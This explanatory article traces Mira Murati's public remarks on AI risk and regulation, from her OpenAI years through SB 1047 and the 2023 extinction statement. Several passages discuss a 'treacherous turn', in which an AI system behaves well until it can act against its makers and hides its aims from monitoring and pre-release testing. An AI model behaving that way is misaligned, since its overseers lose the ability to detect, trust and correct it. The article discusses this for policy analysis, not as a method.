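# Mira Murati's public statements on AI risk and regulation, from OpenAI to Thinking Machines

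## Murati's roles and public remarks before ChatGPT

Mira Murati is an Albanian-born engineer who was chief technology officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from May 2022 until September 2024. She now runs Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company launched in February 2025. In both jobs she has addressed the risks of AI and whether governments should regulate it, through interviews, stage appearances, a public statement she signed, sworn testimony, and company documents. It is hard to judge how much her views changed over those years, rather than just her employer and audience, without first establishing the dates.

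### Career

Murati trained as a mechanical engineer and worked briefly in aerospace. According to Smith (2025), in *Meet Mira Murati, the 36-year-old tech prodigy who shot to fame*, she then joined Tesla, where she was a senior product manager on the Model X, and in 2016 went to Leap Motion, an augmented-reality startup, as vice president of product and engineering. She joined OpenAI in June 2018 as vice president of applied AI and partnerships, became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships in 2020, and became chief technology officer in 2022. Fortune disclosed that it used generative AI for an early draft of Smith's profile, but the profile's dates match those in Fast Company Middle East's *How OpenAI CTO Mira Murati became one of tech's most influential innovators* where the two overlap. The Fast Company article puts her start at Tesla in 2013 and her promotion to chief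 technology officer in May 2022.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Murati ran the company for a few days. She resigned in September 2024, saying she wanted time "to do my own exploration" (O'Brien, 2024, *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*). Thinking Machines launched five months later.

Murati's first post at OpenAI was commercial. The company needed more and more computing power, and selling access to its models was a way to pay for it and, as Fast Company Middle East put it, a way for the technology to learn about the world. By April 2023, when the Associated Press interviewed her for a piece that SecurityWeek ran as *Insider Q&A*, she led the "research, product and safety teams". When she argued that careful release makes AI safer, she was therefore defending her own department's work. That doesn't make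 the argument wrong, but it means she was hardly a neutral judge of it.

Murati's reasons for joining OpenAI are known only from her later recollections. She told Robison and Lev-Ram (2023), in *Who is Mira Murati?*, that she wasn't sure in 2018 that human-level AI would happen, but thought that even getting close would produce "the most important set of technologies" humanity had built. She admitted to Martin Casado of the venture capital firm a16z that she "did not have the same conviction about it" when she joined. Both remarks came after ChatGPT had made such convictions much easier to hold, and neither is good evidence of what she thought about risk five years earlier.

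### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with roughly human-level ability across many kinds of work. Definitions vary, including Murati's own. OpenAI's official definition, quoted in Fast Company Middle East, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Murati set a lower threshold when she described AGI to the Associated Press as systems that generalize across domains and produce significant economic output, at "human-level capability". Speaking with a16z, she cited OpenAI's charter but described a system that can do "the majority of intellectual work" on its own. A system could match people at most tasks without outperforming them, so a forecast about AGI depends on which definition the speaker uses.

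Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the intentions and values of the people it serves. In 2022 this was a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, gives the example that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might respond with similar requests (explain climate change to a six-year-old, explain the big bang) because it had been trained to continue text rather than follow instructions. OpenAI addressed this with a model called InstructGPT. People wrote tens of thousands of good answers for the model to imitate. Then the model produced pairs of answers, reviewers picked the better of each pair, and OpenAI used those choices to train the model toward answers people would prefer. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human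 feedback, and Murati returned to it repeatedly.

When Casado asked, Murati distinguished alignment from misuse, which is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends. She said alignment means the model does what the user intends, while safety also covers users who intend harm. The two goals can conflict, because a model that reliably follows instructions can also follow harmful ones. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told Kahn that InstructGPT followed instructions so well that somebody could easily teach it to be more racist or sexist.

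Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts against the wishes of its makers and users. In a "treacherous turn", the system behaves well until it is able to do otherwise. In the interview with Robison and Lev-Ram, Murati called this one of "two types of misuse", alongside the "normal" type. The label is odd because nobody is misusing a system when it turns on its users. The remedies also differ, since monitoring customers can catch a spammer but does little about a model that is hiding something. Extinction risk, the chance that AI ends humanity or civilization, could come from either misuse or loss of control.

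Iterative deployment means releasing systems in steps, so that real use exposes faults before stronger systems follow. OpenAI did this by keeping GPT-3 on its own computers and letting customers send it requests through a programming interface (API), so it could widen or narrow access or cut off individual customers. With open weights, the developer loses that control, because anyone can download the model's learned parameters, run them and alter them, and the developer cannot undo the release. In a staged release, the developer aims to move gradually from controlled access to open weights, for instance by starting with a monitored service and publishing the weights later.

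### What Murati said in 2022

The public record on Murati before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, is thin. From what there is, it seems only partly right to describe her, as people often do, as a product executive who took up AI's dangers and regulation once the public was paying attention.

There is almost no record of public remarks by Murati from 2018 to 2021, when other people spoke for OpenAI. When GitHub launched its coding assistant Copilot, built on OpenAI's Codex model, in June 2021, Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, described the technology in Tech Brew's *GitHub, OpenAI release GPT-3-autocomplete combo for programmers* (2021). Even in January 2022, when OpenAI announced InstructGPT, Kahn quoted the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Leike. Murati's silence in those years probably reflects the division of labor at OpenAI more than any lack of interest, and it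 isn't evidence about her views either way.

The first substantial text is Ermira Murati (2022), *Language & Coding Creativity*, an essay she signed with her full first name in the spring 2022 issue of Dædalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Most of it describes what OpenAI's models can do. GPT-3 writes a love poem to Maxwell's equations in the style of Pablo Neruda, Codex explains half-finished programs to the programmers who inherit them, and DALL·E, the image generator, designs an armchair shaped like an avocado. Murati treats the effect on jobs lightly, writing that "this does not put human designers out of a job" and that they instead gain "a team of assistants" for the rote work.

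Less than a fifth of Murati's essay deals with harm, and that discussion comes late, but it is specific. She starts with bias, giving the example of a health care provider whose model learned from one group of patients and serves a patient from another group badly. On misuse, she argues that a shortage of people to write the text has limited misinformation, spam, phishing and the abuse of legal and governmental processes, and that language models lower that barrier "significantly". She also complains that the models always give an answer, even when they have no basis for one, and she wants them to become "more truthful and harmless" as they become more capable. She cites InstructGPT as an example of progress. The essay doesn't discuss regulation or the risk of a system escaping human control, though it closes by hoping for powerful AI systems "that do what humans want".

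On June 13, 2022, a few weeks into the new job, Murati spoke at CogX, a technology festival, in a 45-minute session with Jeremy Kahn of Fortune. CogX's agenda entry, *Aligning AI with human intent*, shows that alignment was already the advertised theme. In the blurb, the organizers promised a discussion of the consequences of leaps like DALL·E and GPT-3 and asked what OpenAI would "surprise us with next". No transcript seems to be available, and Kahn's newsletter of the following day, *'Sentient' chatbot story* (2022), is about a Google engineer who believed that a chatbot had become conscious. The session title alone is weak evidence, because Murati may not have chosen it and it doesn't show how much of the session she spent on human intent.

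The best evidence is a conversation at an August 2022 summit held by the venture capital firm Greylock, which released it in September as *AI's Human Factor* (2022). Murati appeared with Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. The host was Reid Hoffman, a Greylock partner and OpenAI backer, so the setting was friendly. Of Murati's five answers, three were about safety or governance, one was about scaling up neural networks, and one was about art. In the answer about art, she compared DALL·E's effect on artists to globalization, with some unwanted effects but more diversity and prosperity overall.

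Murati described iterative deployment when she answered questions about safety for Greylock's audience. She said OpenAI first allowed GPT-3 only for uses such as search and classification because the company was "not quite comfortable with open-ended generation". It brought in outside experts to attack the model and look for failures, and widened access as it learned. She justified releasing models by arguing that a laboratory is bad at guessing their risks. OpenAI had been sure that misinformation would be the main danger from GPT-3, but spam was the bigger problem. Something similar happened with DALL·E: "we were wrong, and the most prominent risk was something else."

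This is a decent but limited argument for releasing models early. It works for harms like spam, which appear quickly and in large numbers and can be stopped. It is much weaker for rare, irreversible harms, because the aim is to avoid learning about those from experience. A company also counts only the abuse it can see. Spam leaves obvious traces in customer accounts, while well-written propaganda may leave none, so some of the surprise could have come from what OpenAI was able to measure. Fast Company Middle East reported a few months later that critics were already calling OpenAI's public testing cavalier.

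Murati conceded to Greylock that having people check the models' output in sensitive uses was "not something that would scale" to more powerful systems, so OpenAI would need techniques to help humans evaluate what those systems produce. This is the closest she is known to have come in 2022 to discussing the problem of control, though she presented it as an engineering task and did not link it to catastrophe. She was more upbeat about InstructGPT. Customers preferred it to the plain model, and she took this to mean that safety had merged with capability and expected it to force a standard on the rest of the industry. There would be less need for rules if safer products always sold better, but customers' preference for a model that does what they ask gives a company no commercial reason to protect everyone else from those requests.

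Murati spoke only briefly about rules. She said OpenAI was working with other developers on standard practices for deployment. When an audience member asked about large-scale effects on society, she answered that "we have to think about AI like electricity", with governance in a global setting and input from many fields. She named no law, agency or treaty. Li, not Murati, talked about working with regulators, about guardrails and innovation, and about the concentration of computing power, data and talent in a few companies.

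Murati's last appearance before ChatGPT was on Trevor Noah's Daily Show in late October 2022. It had the largest audience of the four appearances and was apparently the lightest discussion. Comedy Central's episode listing, *Trevor Highlights Arizona's Ultra-MAGA Governor Candidate Kari Lake*, lists her as a guest discussing DALL-E. One remark survives in TIME's *The Creator of ChatGPT Thinks AI Should Be Regulated* (2023), which quotes her telling Noah that AI would create new jobs and destroy some, "but I'm optimistic". The remark is already less breezy than the line about designers in the essay, although a single clipped quotation is weak evidence.

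The product label fits the essay and the television appearance, but it fits the Greylock conversation poorly. Murati regularly discussed alignment and misuse before ChatGPT. In the 2022 remarks that survive as text, she does not mention extinction or a system turning on its makers, and she does not plainly call for government regulation. That call first appears in the TIME interview of February 2023. It is therefore wrong to claim that she became interested in safety only after ChatGPT, though she may well have started talking about government rules after its release.

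### Kinds of record

The material from 2023 on is much more plentiful and varied. Most of it consists of interviews that journalists edited. The Associated Press cut its conversation "for length and clarity", and Fortune did much the same. An edited interview is good evidence that Murati held a position and was willing to be quoted on it, but poor evidence of her exact wording. If a subject is missing, the reporter may not have asked about it or an editor may have cut the answer. Full transcripts are better, but they also contain errors. Greylock's repeats one long exchange and has models coming into "conduct" with the real world, apparently a mistake for "contact".

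A signature on a public statement shows what wording the signer accepted, but not their reasons or whether they think the danger is likely or merely possible. Testimony under oath, unlike an interview, carries a legal penalty for lying. But lawyers choose the questions to win a case, and they mostly want to know who said what to whom, so testimony is strong evidence of events and usually weak evidence of a witness's general opinions.

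Company texts are the hardest to use as evidence of Murati's own views. In June 2022 OpenAI and two other developers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published joint principles for deploying language models. As Kahn summarized them, developers should publish terms of use and enforce them, work to reduce unintended harm at every stage, tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and share what they learn about misuse. Murati spoke in favor of that kind of cooperation at Greylock two months later, so it's fair to say she supported it. But the document doesn't show which of the principles she wrote, argued for or merely accepted. Texts published by Thinking Machines have the same limitation, even though she runs the company.

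## Interviews on risk and regulation as OpenAI's technology chief, 2023 to 2024

After ChatGPT came out, reporters began asking Murati about policy as well as products. Between February 2023 and June 2024, several asked her similar questions about what worried her and whether governments should step in, so her answers from this period are easier to compare than her scattered remarks from 2022.

### TIME and the Associated Press, early 2023

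TIME published its interview with Murati on February 5, 2023. When asked whether she had misgivings about the technology, she listed unsolved problems, beginning with how to get a model to do what people want. Asked for the key ethical question, she said that AI "can be misused, or it can be used by bad actors", and that somebody had to work out how to govern its use globally. The interviewer then asked whether such questions should be left to companies or regulated by governments. Murati answered that OpenAI was "a small group of people" and needed far more input, including from "regulators and governments and everyone else". She said it was "not too early" when asked whether it was too early for policymakers to get involved.

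TIME ran this online under a headline saying that ChatGPT's creator thought AI should be regulated. The print version, *Keeping AI in Check* (Simons, 2023), had the subtitle "Why ChatGPT's creator is pro-regulation", and Fortune's write-up of the same day, *ChatGPT must be regulated and A.I. ‘can be used by bad actors’* (Mollman, 2023), used the stronger "must". Murati's printed answers are milder than any of these. "Input" from regulators could mean a hearing, a voluntary code or a statute. The interviewer used the word "regulations" and she did not object, so the headline has some basis, but it is an editor's inference. In February she committed herself only to early government involvement of some kind.

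Murati went further in April, when O'Brien (2023) asked her in an Associated Press interview, carried by SecurityWeek, whether governments should regulate these systems. She replied, "Yeah, absolutely. These systems should be regulated." She described OpenAI's work with other developers on basic standards for releasing language models, but said that "a lot more needs to happen" and that government regulators should be "very involved". This is the first unambiguous statement of her support for regulation, and it shows that she didn't consider developers' own standards enough. She didn't say what powers a regulator should have.

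In the same interview, Murati said OpenAI was "far from the point of having a safe, reliable, aligned AGI system". Her forecast was about safe AGI and did not rule out unsafe AGI arriving sooner, which would be the worrying case. O'Brien did not press her on this distinction in the published questions.

By then she also had a slogan for her 2022 argument for releasing models early: developers need "contact with reality", in a way that is "controlled and low risk". As an example of how hard it is to fix a model, she said that OpenAI had tried to reduce bias in DALL·E by changing the ratio of female to male images in the training data. Many of those images turned out to be sexual, so the change introduced a different bias, and OpenAI had to adjust the data again. The example is a good argument for checking the effects of every fix but a weaker one for releasing models to the public, since a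 company can audit its training data and its model's output before release.

In April, while answering a question about the open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development, Murati defended the release of GPT-4 by citing OpenAI's six months of safety work, slow rollout and many guardrails. She said the model was not easily accessible to everyone, "and it's certainly not open source". She was counting closed weights as a safeguard, which matters more in hindsight because the company she went on to found turned to open weights. But she was talking about GPT-4 at that time and did not offer a general rule. Keeping the model closed also protected OpenAI's business, so safety may not have been the only reason.

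### Audits, addiction and "something else"

In *Inside OpenAI, the Architect of ChatGPT*, a podcast episode released in June 2023, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Murati whether she would support a federal agency that tests technology as the Food and Drug Administration tests drugs (Chang, 2023). Murati said it would be very helpful to have "some sort of trusted authority" that could audit AI systems against "agreed upon principles", and to have standards for predicting what a system will be able to do.

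An auditor is more specific than "very involved" regulators, but less than the FDA-style regulator Chang had suggested. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, while an auditor may only be able to report what it finds. Murati did not say whether hers could stop a release, whether it would be part of the government, or who would agree on the principles. Altman had gone further a month earlier, when he told a Senate hearing that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale and revoke those licenses if necessary.

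Chang also asked whether people who talk about human extinction are wrong. Murati said there was "certainly a risk" that AI systems able to set their own goals would decide those goals were not aligned with ours and that they gained nothing from having humans around. She did not think recent events had raised or lowered that risk, and she thought it had been "quite hyped". She described her own view as "a bit more pragmatic". She said some dangers already exist and are very likely to affect people, and that if developers can't handle those while the stakes are low, they have little hope of handling worse ones.

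This has some merit, because institutions learn from practice. But it assumes that the later problem resembles the earlier ones. A developer could become very good at stopping spammers and still make no progress on a system that conceals its aims.

At a live event in August 2023, Martin Casado of a16z ended by asking Murati whether she was a doomer, an accelerationist or something else. "Let me say something else," she answered, laughing, according to a16z's transcript. She had just volunteered that very powerful models bring "the fear" of misalignment with human intentions, and that OpenAI had put together a team to work on it. Her joke shows that she wanted neither label, which was also convenient for the technology chief of a company courting both investors and safety researchers.

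In September, at the Atlantic Festival in Washington, Murati raised a different kind of harm, addiction. She said that as AI systems become more capable, developers might design them in the wrong way, so that they become "extremely addictive and we sort of become enslaved to them". She said nobody would know in advance how people would respond: "We have to discover, we have to learn, and we have to explore." These quotations are second-hand, from Blaze Media's *AI could become 'extremely addictive' and 'enslave' people*, which took the main one from the Epoch Times.

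By "enslave", Murati almost certainly meant compulsive use, though a reader could easily take the word for a warning about machines seizing power. She had told Chang in June that people were already "almost like enslaved" to their keyboards and touch screens, and the festival remark extends the same metaphor. Addiction fits neither of her usual categories, because no user has bad intentions and no system has escaped anyone's control. The product works, people can't put it down, and the company may well profit. That looks like a natural case for outside rules, since the developer has an incentive to let the problem continue. In the surviving quotations, Murati instead talked about research and about weighing a technology's value against its risks.

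### Fortune, October 2023

Murati's fullest statement of her views on catastrophic risk from her years at OpenAI is her interview with Robison and Lev-Ram, published in Fortune on October 5. The reporters opened the discussion of risk by saying that ChatGPT had set off an arms race with Google and others, and asked what the downside was. "I think the downside is a race to the bottom on safety," Murati replied. She said each company had to commit to staying out of that race and "resist the pressures". She thought OpenAI had the right incentives to do so, and that competition was otherwise good for progress and for products.

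A race to the bottom is a collective action problem. Each developer might prefer that everyone test carefully, but any developer that slows down alone loses ground to the others, so voluntary promises are a weak remedy. The usual remedy is a rule that binds all of them. This would have been the obvious place for Murati to ask for one, but she didn't, at least in the edited text of the interview.

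The reporters pressed her on whether those incentives would survive investors who expect a return. She was confident in "the structure of our incentives", but less confident about predicting what new models would be able to do. She said safety had to become part of how a company operates and "can't just be policies and ideas". OpenAI's structure had a nonprofit board at the top. Six weeks later that board fired Altman, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him had lost their seats. She couldn't fairly have been expected to foresee this, but it counts heavily against her confidence in the structure.

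In the interview, Murati said that if a new image model turned out to be very good at photorealistic faces, OpenAI would ask outside experts how much damage someone could do with that ability, add restrictions, and then check that the restrictions had not ruined the product. She said DALL·E 3 was refusing some requests for faces because the technology was new, and that it would become "more permissive" as OpenAI learned more, adding that "that's been the trend". Iterative deployment, as she described it, therefore tends to loosen restrictions over time, and a harm that takes years to show up may appear only after the restrictions are gone.

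Robison and Lev-Ram noted that Murati had called herself pro-regulation, and asked her which one or two pieces of regulation were most important to put in place quickly and what concerned her most. She said the most important thing people could do was understand the technology, and then named two areas.

The first was infrastructure. OpenAI wanted its technology "deeply embedded" in systems like the electrical system, which would take a regulatory framework as well as technical work. A power company is more likely to buy AI once a regulator has told it what is acceptable, so such rules would both protect the public and open a market for OpenAI.

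The second area was models with what she called "dangerous capabilities", where she distinguished ordinary misuse from a treacherous turn. Although she did not say so, the distinction affects what laws need to cover. Rules about customers' access can limit misuse, but rules against a treacherous turn have to cover how a company trains and tests a model before release, because a deceptive system would also behave well in use.

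Murati said the technology would probably affect international politics more than anything humans had built before, and that the closest comparison was nuclear weapons. The question was how to "build regulation that will mitigate that". She seems to have been comparing the stakes, not the institutions. Taken literally, the comparison would commit her to treaties, inspections, tight restrictions on materials and a ban on private companies selling access, because that is how governments control nuclear weapons. The comparison also fails where she used it, because a warhead has no aims of its own and cannot pretend to be harmless, so nuclear regulation offers no precedent for dealing with a treacherous turn.

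When an interviewer asked for one or two pieces of regulation, Murati named two topics, infrastructure and dangerous models. This was more specific than what she had told TIME or the Associated Press, but she did not name a bill, agency or treaty, give a threshold for deciding which models count as dangerous, or mention penalties.

In the last exchange, Robison and Lev-Ram described one camp that expects utopia and another that sees an existential threat, and asked Murati what she hoped for. She said both outcomes were possible and that she was "very optimistic" that people could make AI go well. She said that misuse of AI, like misuse of earlier tools, could lead to horrible and even catastrophic events, but that AI was unique because it could also lead to "basically the end of civilization". She saw "some small chance" of that, so she thought it was "very much worth thinking about".

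Fortune printed the key sentence with an editor's insertion, as "[only] a small chance". Without the added word she sounds a little less dismissive. She gave no number in either version, and "small" could cover anything from one in ten thousand to one in ten. Her statement shows that she took the possibility seriously enough to affirm it in a business magazine, but it doesn't show how much caution she thought it justified. For reassurance she pointed to OpenAI's Superalignment project, which had "a whole team" and "a ton of compute power". OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

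### Dartmouth and Washington, June 2024

On June 8, 2024, Murati returned to Dartmouth, where she had studied engineering, for a public conversation the day before the college gave her an honorary degree. Jeffrey Blackburn, a Dartmouth trustee and former Amazon executive, moderated. Lake (2024) reported in *AI could kill creative jobs* that, while discussing the entertainment industry, Murati said some creative jobs might go away, "but maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place". The remark spread quickly and overshadowed the rest of the conversation. Screenwriters and actors had gone on strike the year before, partly over AI.

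Lake left out the end of Murati's sentence, which limited her point to jobs whose output "is not very high quality". Elliott (2024) included it in *OpenAI's Mira Murati has it all wrong*, a guest column in the student newspaper, but still objected. He argued that OpenAI had built its models on the work of people in creative jobs, so it was ungrateful for an OpenAI executive to wonder whether those jobs should have existed. He also thought she had confused how well someone does a job with whether the job should exist. This second criticism holds even with the full quotation. People who are still learning produce a lot of mediocre illustration and copywriting, and if those jobs disappear, it isn't obvious where good illustrators will come from.

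Murati came closest to replying in a post on X later that month, quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Doesn’t Need Safety Lessons from Ilya's Safe Superintelligence*. She wrote that protecting and strengthening the most valuable aspects of creativity was "fundamental to our human experience", and described OpenAI's testing and gradual releases. In the quoted passages, she neither apologized for the remark nor defended it. In 2022 she had written that DALL·E would not put designers out of work, but by 2024 she expected job losses and did not seem to regret some of them.

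Murati was clearer about regulation at Dartmouth than the coverage suggested. "We've been advocating for more regulation on the frontier models," she said, according to Analytics India Magazine, adding that such models have remarkable abilities but also "a downside because of misuse". She also said OpenAI was giving the government early access to new models. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), the engineering school's own report, says she wanted regulation for advanced systems where the risk of harm is high. This position was narrower than her answer to the Associated Press, which had covered "these systems" in general. Her reason also differed from the one in Fortune, since her reported remarks at Dartmouth mention misuse but not a treacherous turn.

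When Blackburn brought up a fake video of Ukraine's president appearing to surrender, Murati said that "it's our responsibility how it's used", but that OpenAI shared this responsibility with government, the media and civil society. She said that sharing it meant giving people access to the tools. Her view fairly describes how societies adapt to a technology, but it is incomplete as a guide to policy because it leaves open who is liable for a particular failure, which a law has to settle.

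Murati's central claim in the talk was that capability and safety "go hand-in-hand", because it is easier to direct a smarter system by telling it not to do something. She had told the Associated Press much the same in 2023, that a model has to understand a high-level instruction before anyone can make it follow one. This is convincing for everyday failures, since plenty of bad output comes from a model misreading a request, and a better model misreads fewer. But a system can understand an instruction without being inclined to obey it. The treacherous turn she described to Fortune requires a system that understands its makers very well. Greater capability makes that danger worse unless something else ensures that the system has the right aims.

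Within days, Murati faced much tougher questions in Washington, in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on ScarJo Controversy, Sam Altman & Disinfo Fears* (Swisher, 2024). Swisher reminded her that Jan Leike, who had just resigned as a leader of the Superalignment team, had written that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Murati disagreed, saying that Leike's team was only one of OpenAI's safety teams and that the company had released its models very safely. Swisher put a harsher criticism to her, that OpenAI's leaders warn of doom while selling the product, so people conclude that they just want the money. Murati called that "overly cynical" and said that "all you need to see is the track record".

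The track record is relevant to whether ChatGPT was safe to release, but it doesn't really address the criticism from Leike, whose team existed to prepare for systems far more powerful than any OpenAI had released. Murati conceded part of the point by saying that OpenAI and the whole industry needed to "double down" on safety, security and "regulatory engagement". "Regulatory engagement" is softer than the phrase she had used at Dartmouth that same month.

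Swisher finished by asking Murati what worried her most. Murati said the biggest risk was misunderstanding the technology. She then turned to persuasion, saying AI could influence people so strongly that someone could use it to control a society, which she called "incredibly scary". Two earlier interviewers had asked her similar open questions. She told Chang in 2023 that one of her greatest worries was models making things up, and she raised dangerous capabilities and the treacherous turn with Fortune. Three answers in three settings are too few to show that she was retreating from talk of catastrophe. She also told Swisher that something so powerful carries the potential for "some catastrophic risk", and her answer about persuasion came after several minutes on disinformation in an election year.

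### California's SB 1047

That summer California's legislature took up a bill that closely matched one of her two topics from Fortune. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have been the first American law to require developers of large-scale AI models to test them for safety, Fortune (2024) reported shortly before the vote. According to an earlier Fortune article (2024), the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million and used a very high level of computing power to train a model. It required them to test and monitor for "dangerous capabilities", such as helping to create weapons of mass destruction or to attack critical infrastructure.

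OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill. In a letter to Wiener dated August 21, 2024, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that the federal government should regulate them. The company wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that the federal government has the relevant experts, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California. It said states could deal with narrower problems like deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in a response quoted by Digital Trends that the company's preference for federal rules was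 not in good faith, because Congress had made clear that it would not pass meaningful AI regulation.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed the letter. Murati did not, and she seems to have made no public remark on SB 1047. Her earlier statements don't settle which side she would have taken. She had asked for more regulation of frontier models two months before, which suggests she might have supported the bill. But she had also talked about governing AI globally and had never asked for state laws in these interviews, so she could have agreed with Kwon without contradicting herself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September, a few days after she announced she was leaving OpenAI.

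### Do leading firms gain from the rules they ask for?

People have been suspicious of AI executives who ask for regulation since at least May 2023, when, as Fortune noted, many distrusted Altman's Senate appearance. The worry is familiar in economics as regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the body meant to police it. Testing, paperwork and lawyers cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one, so a rich company can afford them and a new rival may not be able to. Officials also depend on the leading developers for technical advice, and these developers naturally recommend what they already do. Asking for a law also makes a company look responsible, even if none follows.

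Parts of the record support this. Murati told the Associated Press about standards that developers had worked out among themselves. The auditor she described to Chang would apply "agreed upon principles", but she did not say who had to agree on them. OpenAI's letter to Wiener is stronger evidence. In it, OpenAI praised voluntary federal commitments partly because they "reinforced our existing practices", and a company gives up little by supporting rules it already follows.

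SB 1047 fits poorly with the simplest form of the objection, though. The $100 million threshold spared small developers and put the burden on OpenAI and its largest competitors. A company that wanted regulation to keep out newcomers might still have disliked the bill because it left them alone, but it is hard to claim that OpenAI was eager for strict rules of any sort. The investors weren't repeating a shared message either. Reid Hoffman, Murati's host at Greylock the year before, told Chang that starting to regulate now would be "broadly dangerous and destructive", in the same podcast episode in which Murati welcomed an auditor. The suspicion that best fits the events of 2024 is that OpenAI found it easy to favor regulation in general but hard to accept a particular law.

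Defenders of the companies can also reply that a rule can serve a company's interests and still be good. Drug makers and patients both benefit when the public trusts medicines. Someone has to explain to legislators how these models work, and Murati's plea to TIME for "a ton more input" from outside was, on its face, a request to reduce the developers' influence. The better test is whether a proposal would make the company do something it would rather not do, under an enforcer it doesn't choose. SB 1047 met that test, which is presumably part of why OpenAI fought it. Murati's own proposals were never detailed enough to be judged this way.

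## The extinction statement and the court testimony

Murati's interviews don't make clear how seriously she took the worst outcomes, or how far she believed her own reassurances about OpenAI. There is more formal evidence in the public statement about the risk of extinction from AI that she signed in May 2023, and in her later sworn testimony about the crisis that nearly broke up OpenAI that November.

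### One sentence about extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Murati as a signatory, with the title "CTO, OpenAI". She was an early signer, since InformationWeek's launch coverage, *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*, also names her. The organizers confirmed signatures by email or in person, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

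Altman also signed the statement, as did Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and two more of its co-founders, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Other signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Meta's leaders did not sign. Because so many senior people at OpenAI signed, Murati's signature is weaker evidence of her own views than it would have been if she had signed alone, and a refusal from the chief technology officer might have been harder to explain.

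The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, and it doesn't explain how extinction would happen. A signer could be worried about terrorists with an engineered virus, a system that escapes control, or both. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, defended the brevity in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), saying that longer statements can bury the message and that "people might object to small details". He hoped the statement would prompt others to think about policies.

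The statement gives no probability of extinction. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at one in three, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million deaths on average. Murati's signature shows that she accepted extinction as a real risk that deserved worldwide attention. It is compatible with the "small chance" of the end of civilization that she described to Fortune that October.

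It is harder to reconcile with her remark to Emily Chang that the danger had been "quite hyped". Chang's podcast came out in June 2023, just after the statement, but in 2026 Chang recalled interviewing Murati in "early 2023", so Murati may have made the remark before the statement. A person can also think others exaggerate a risk and still want governments to work on it.

### The letter she wouldn't have signed

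Two months before the statement, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on building AI models more powerful than GPT-4. Its signers included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. When the Associated Press asked Murati about the letter in April, in an interview that SecurityWeek carried, she said some of the risks it raised were "completely valid" and that OpenAI had discussed them openly for years. But she also said, "I don't think signing a letter is an effective way to build safety mechanisms", and she did not think a letter could coordinate the companies involved. She said some of the claims about GPT-4 and GPT-5 were "just plain untrue", and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so for six months.

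Weeks later she signed the extinction statement, which looks a lot like a letter. Her objection to false claims doesn't apply to it, because it contained no claims about OpenAI. It also demanded no action, so she could sign it while believing that a pause was a bad idea. Altman also signed the statement after criticizing the earlier letter. According to Meyer, he had faulted that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", an objection that didn't apply to the new statement because it didn't mention a pause.

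Murati's other, more general objection was that signing things doesn't build safety mechanisms. This is harder to reconcile with her signature, because it applies to one sentence as much as to a long letter. The best defense is that the statement was meant to do less. The Center for AI Safety wanted to "open up discussion" and create "common knowledge" that many experts took the most severe risks seriously, so that each expert would know the others were worried and know that the others knew it too. Murati could have thought that a signature would help make the subject respectable, even if it didn't help anyone design a safeguard.

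This defense doesn't fully answer her point about coordination. Companies can agree on limits more easily once each knows that its rivals share its fears, so common knowledge is a step toward coordination. Murati had at least come to think that some statements were worth signing. The two positions are compatible, but when she dismissed letters in general in April, she was probably responding to one in particular.

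A more cynical explanation is that the pause would have hurt OpenAI, while the statement did not. But if, by Murati's own account, OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 for six months anyway, a six-month pause for everybody might have suited it well, since its rivals were trying to catch up with GPT-4. A pause could still have been unwelcome if it set a precedent or lasted longer than planned. Murati never seems to have explained publicly why she signed the statement after dismissing the call for a pause.

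### Was it marketing?

Critics immediately questioned the motives behind the statement. Meyer argued that the lack of detail appealed to people like Altman because the statement "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" without committing AI companies to anything that might limit them later. The futurist Daniel Jeffries called AI risk "a status game" and wrote, in a tweet that InformationWeek quoted, "Looks good. Costs nothing." Emily Bender, a computational linguist, objected instead that talk of "Skynet" distracted from the harm companies were already doing.

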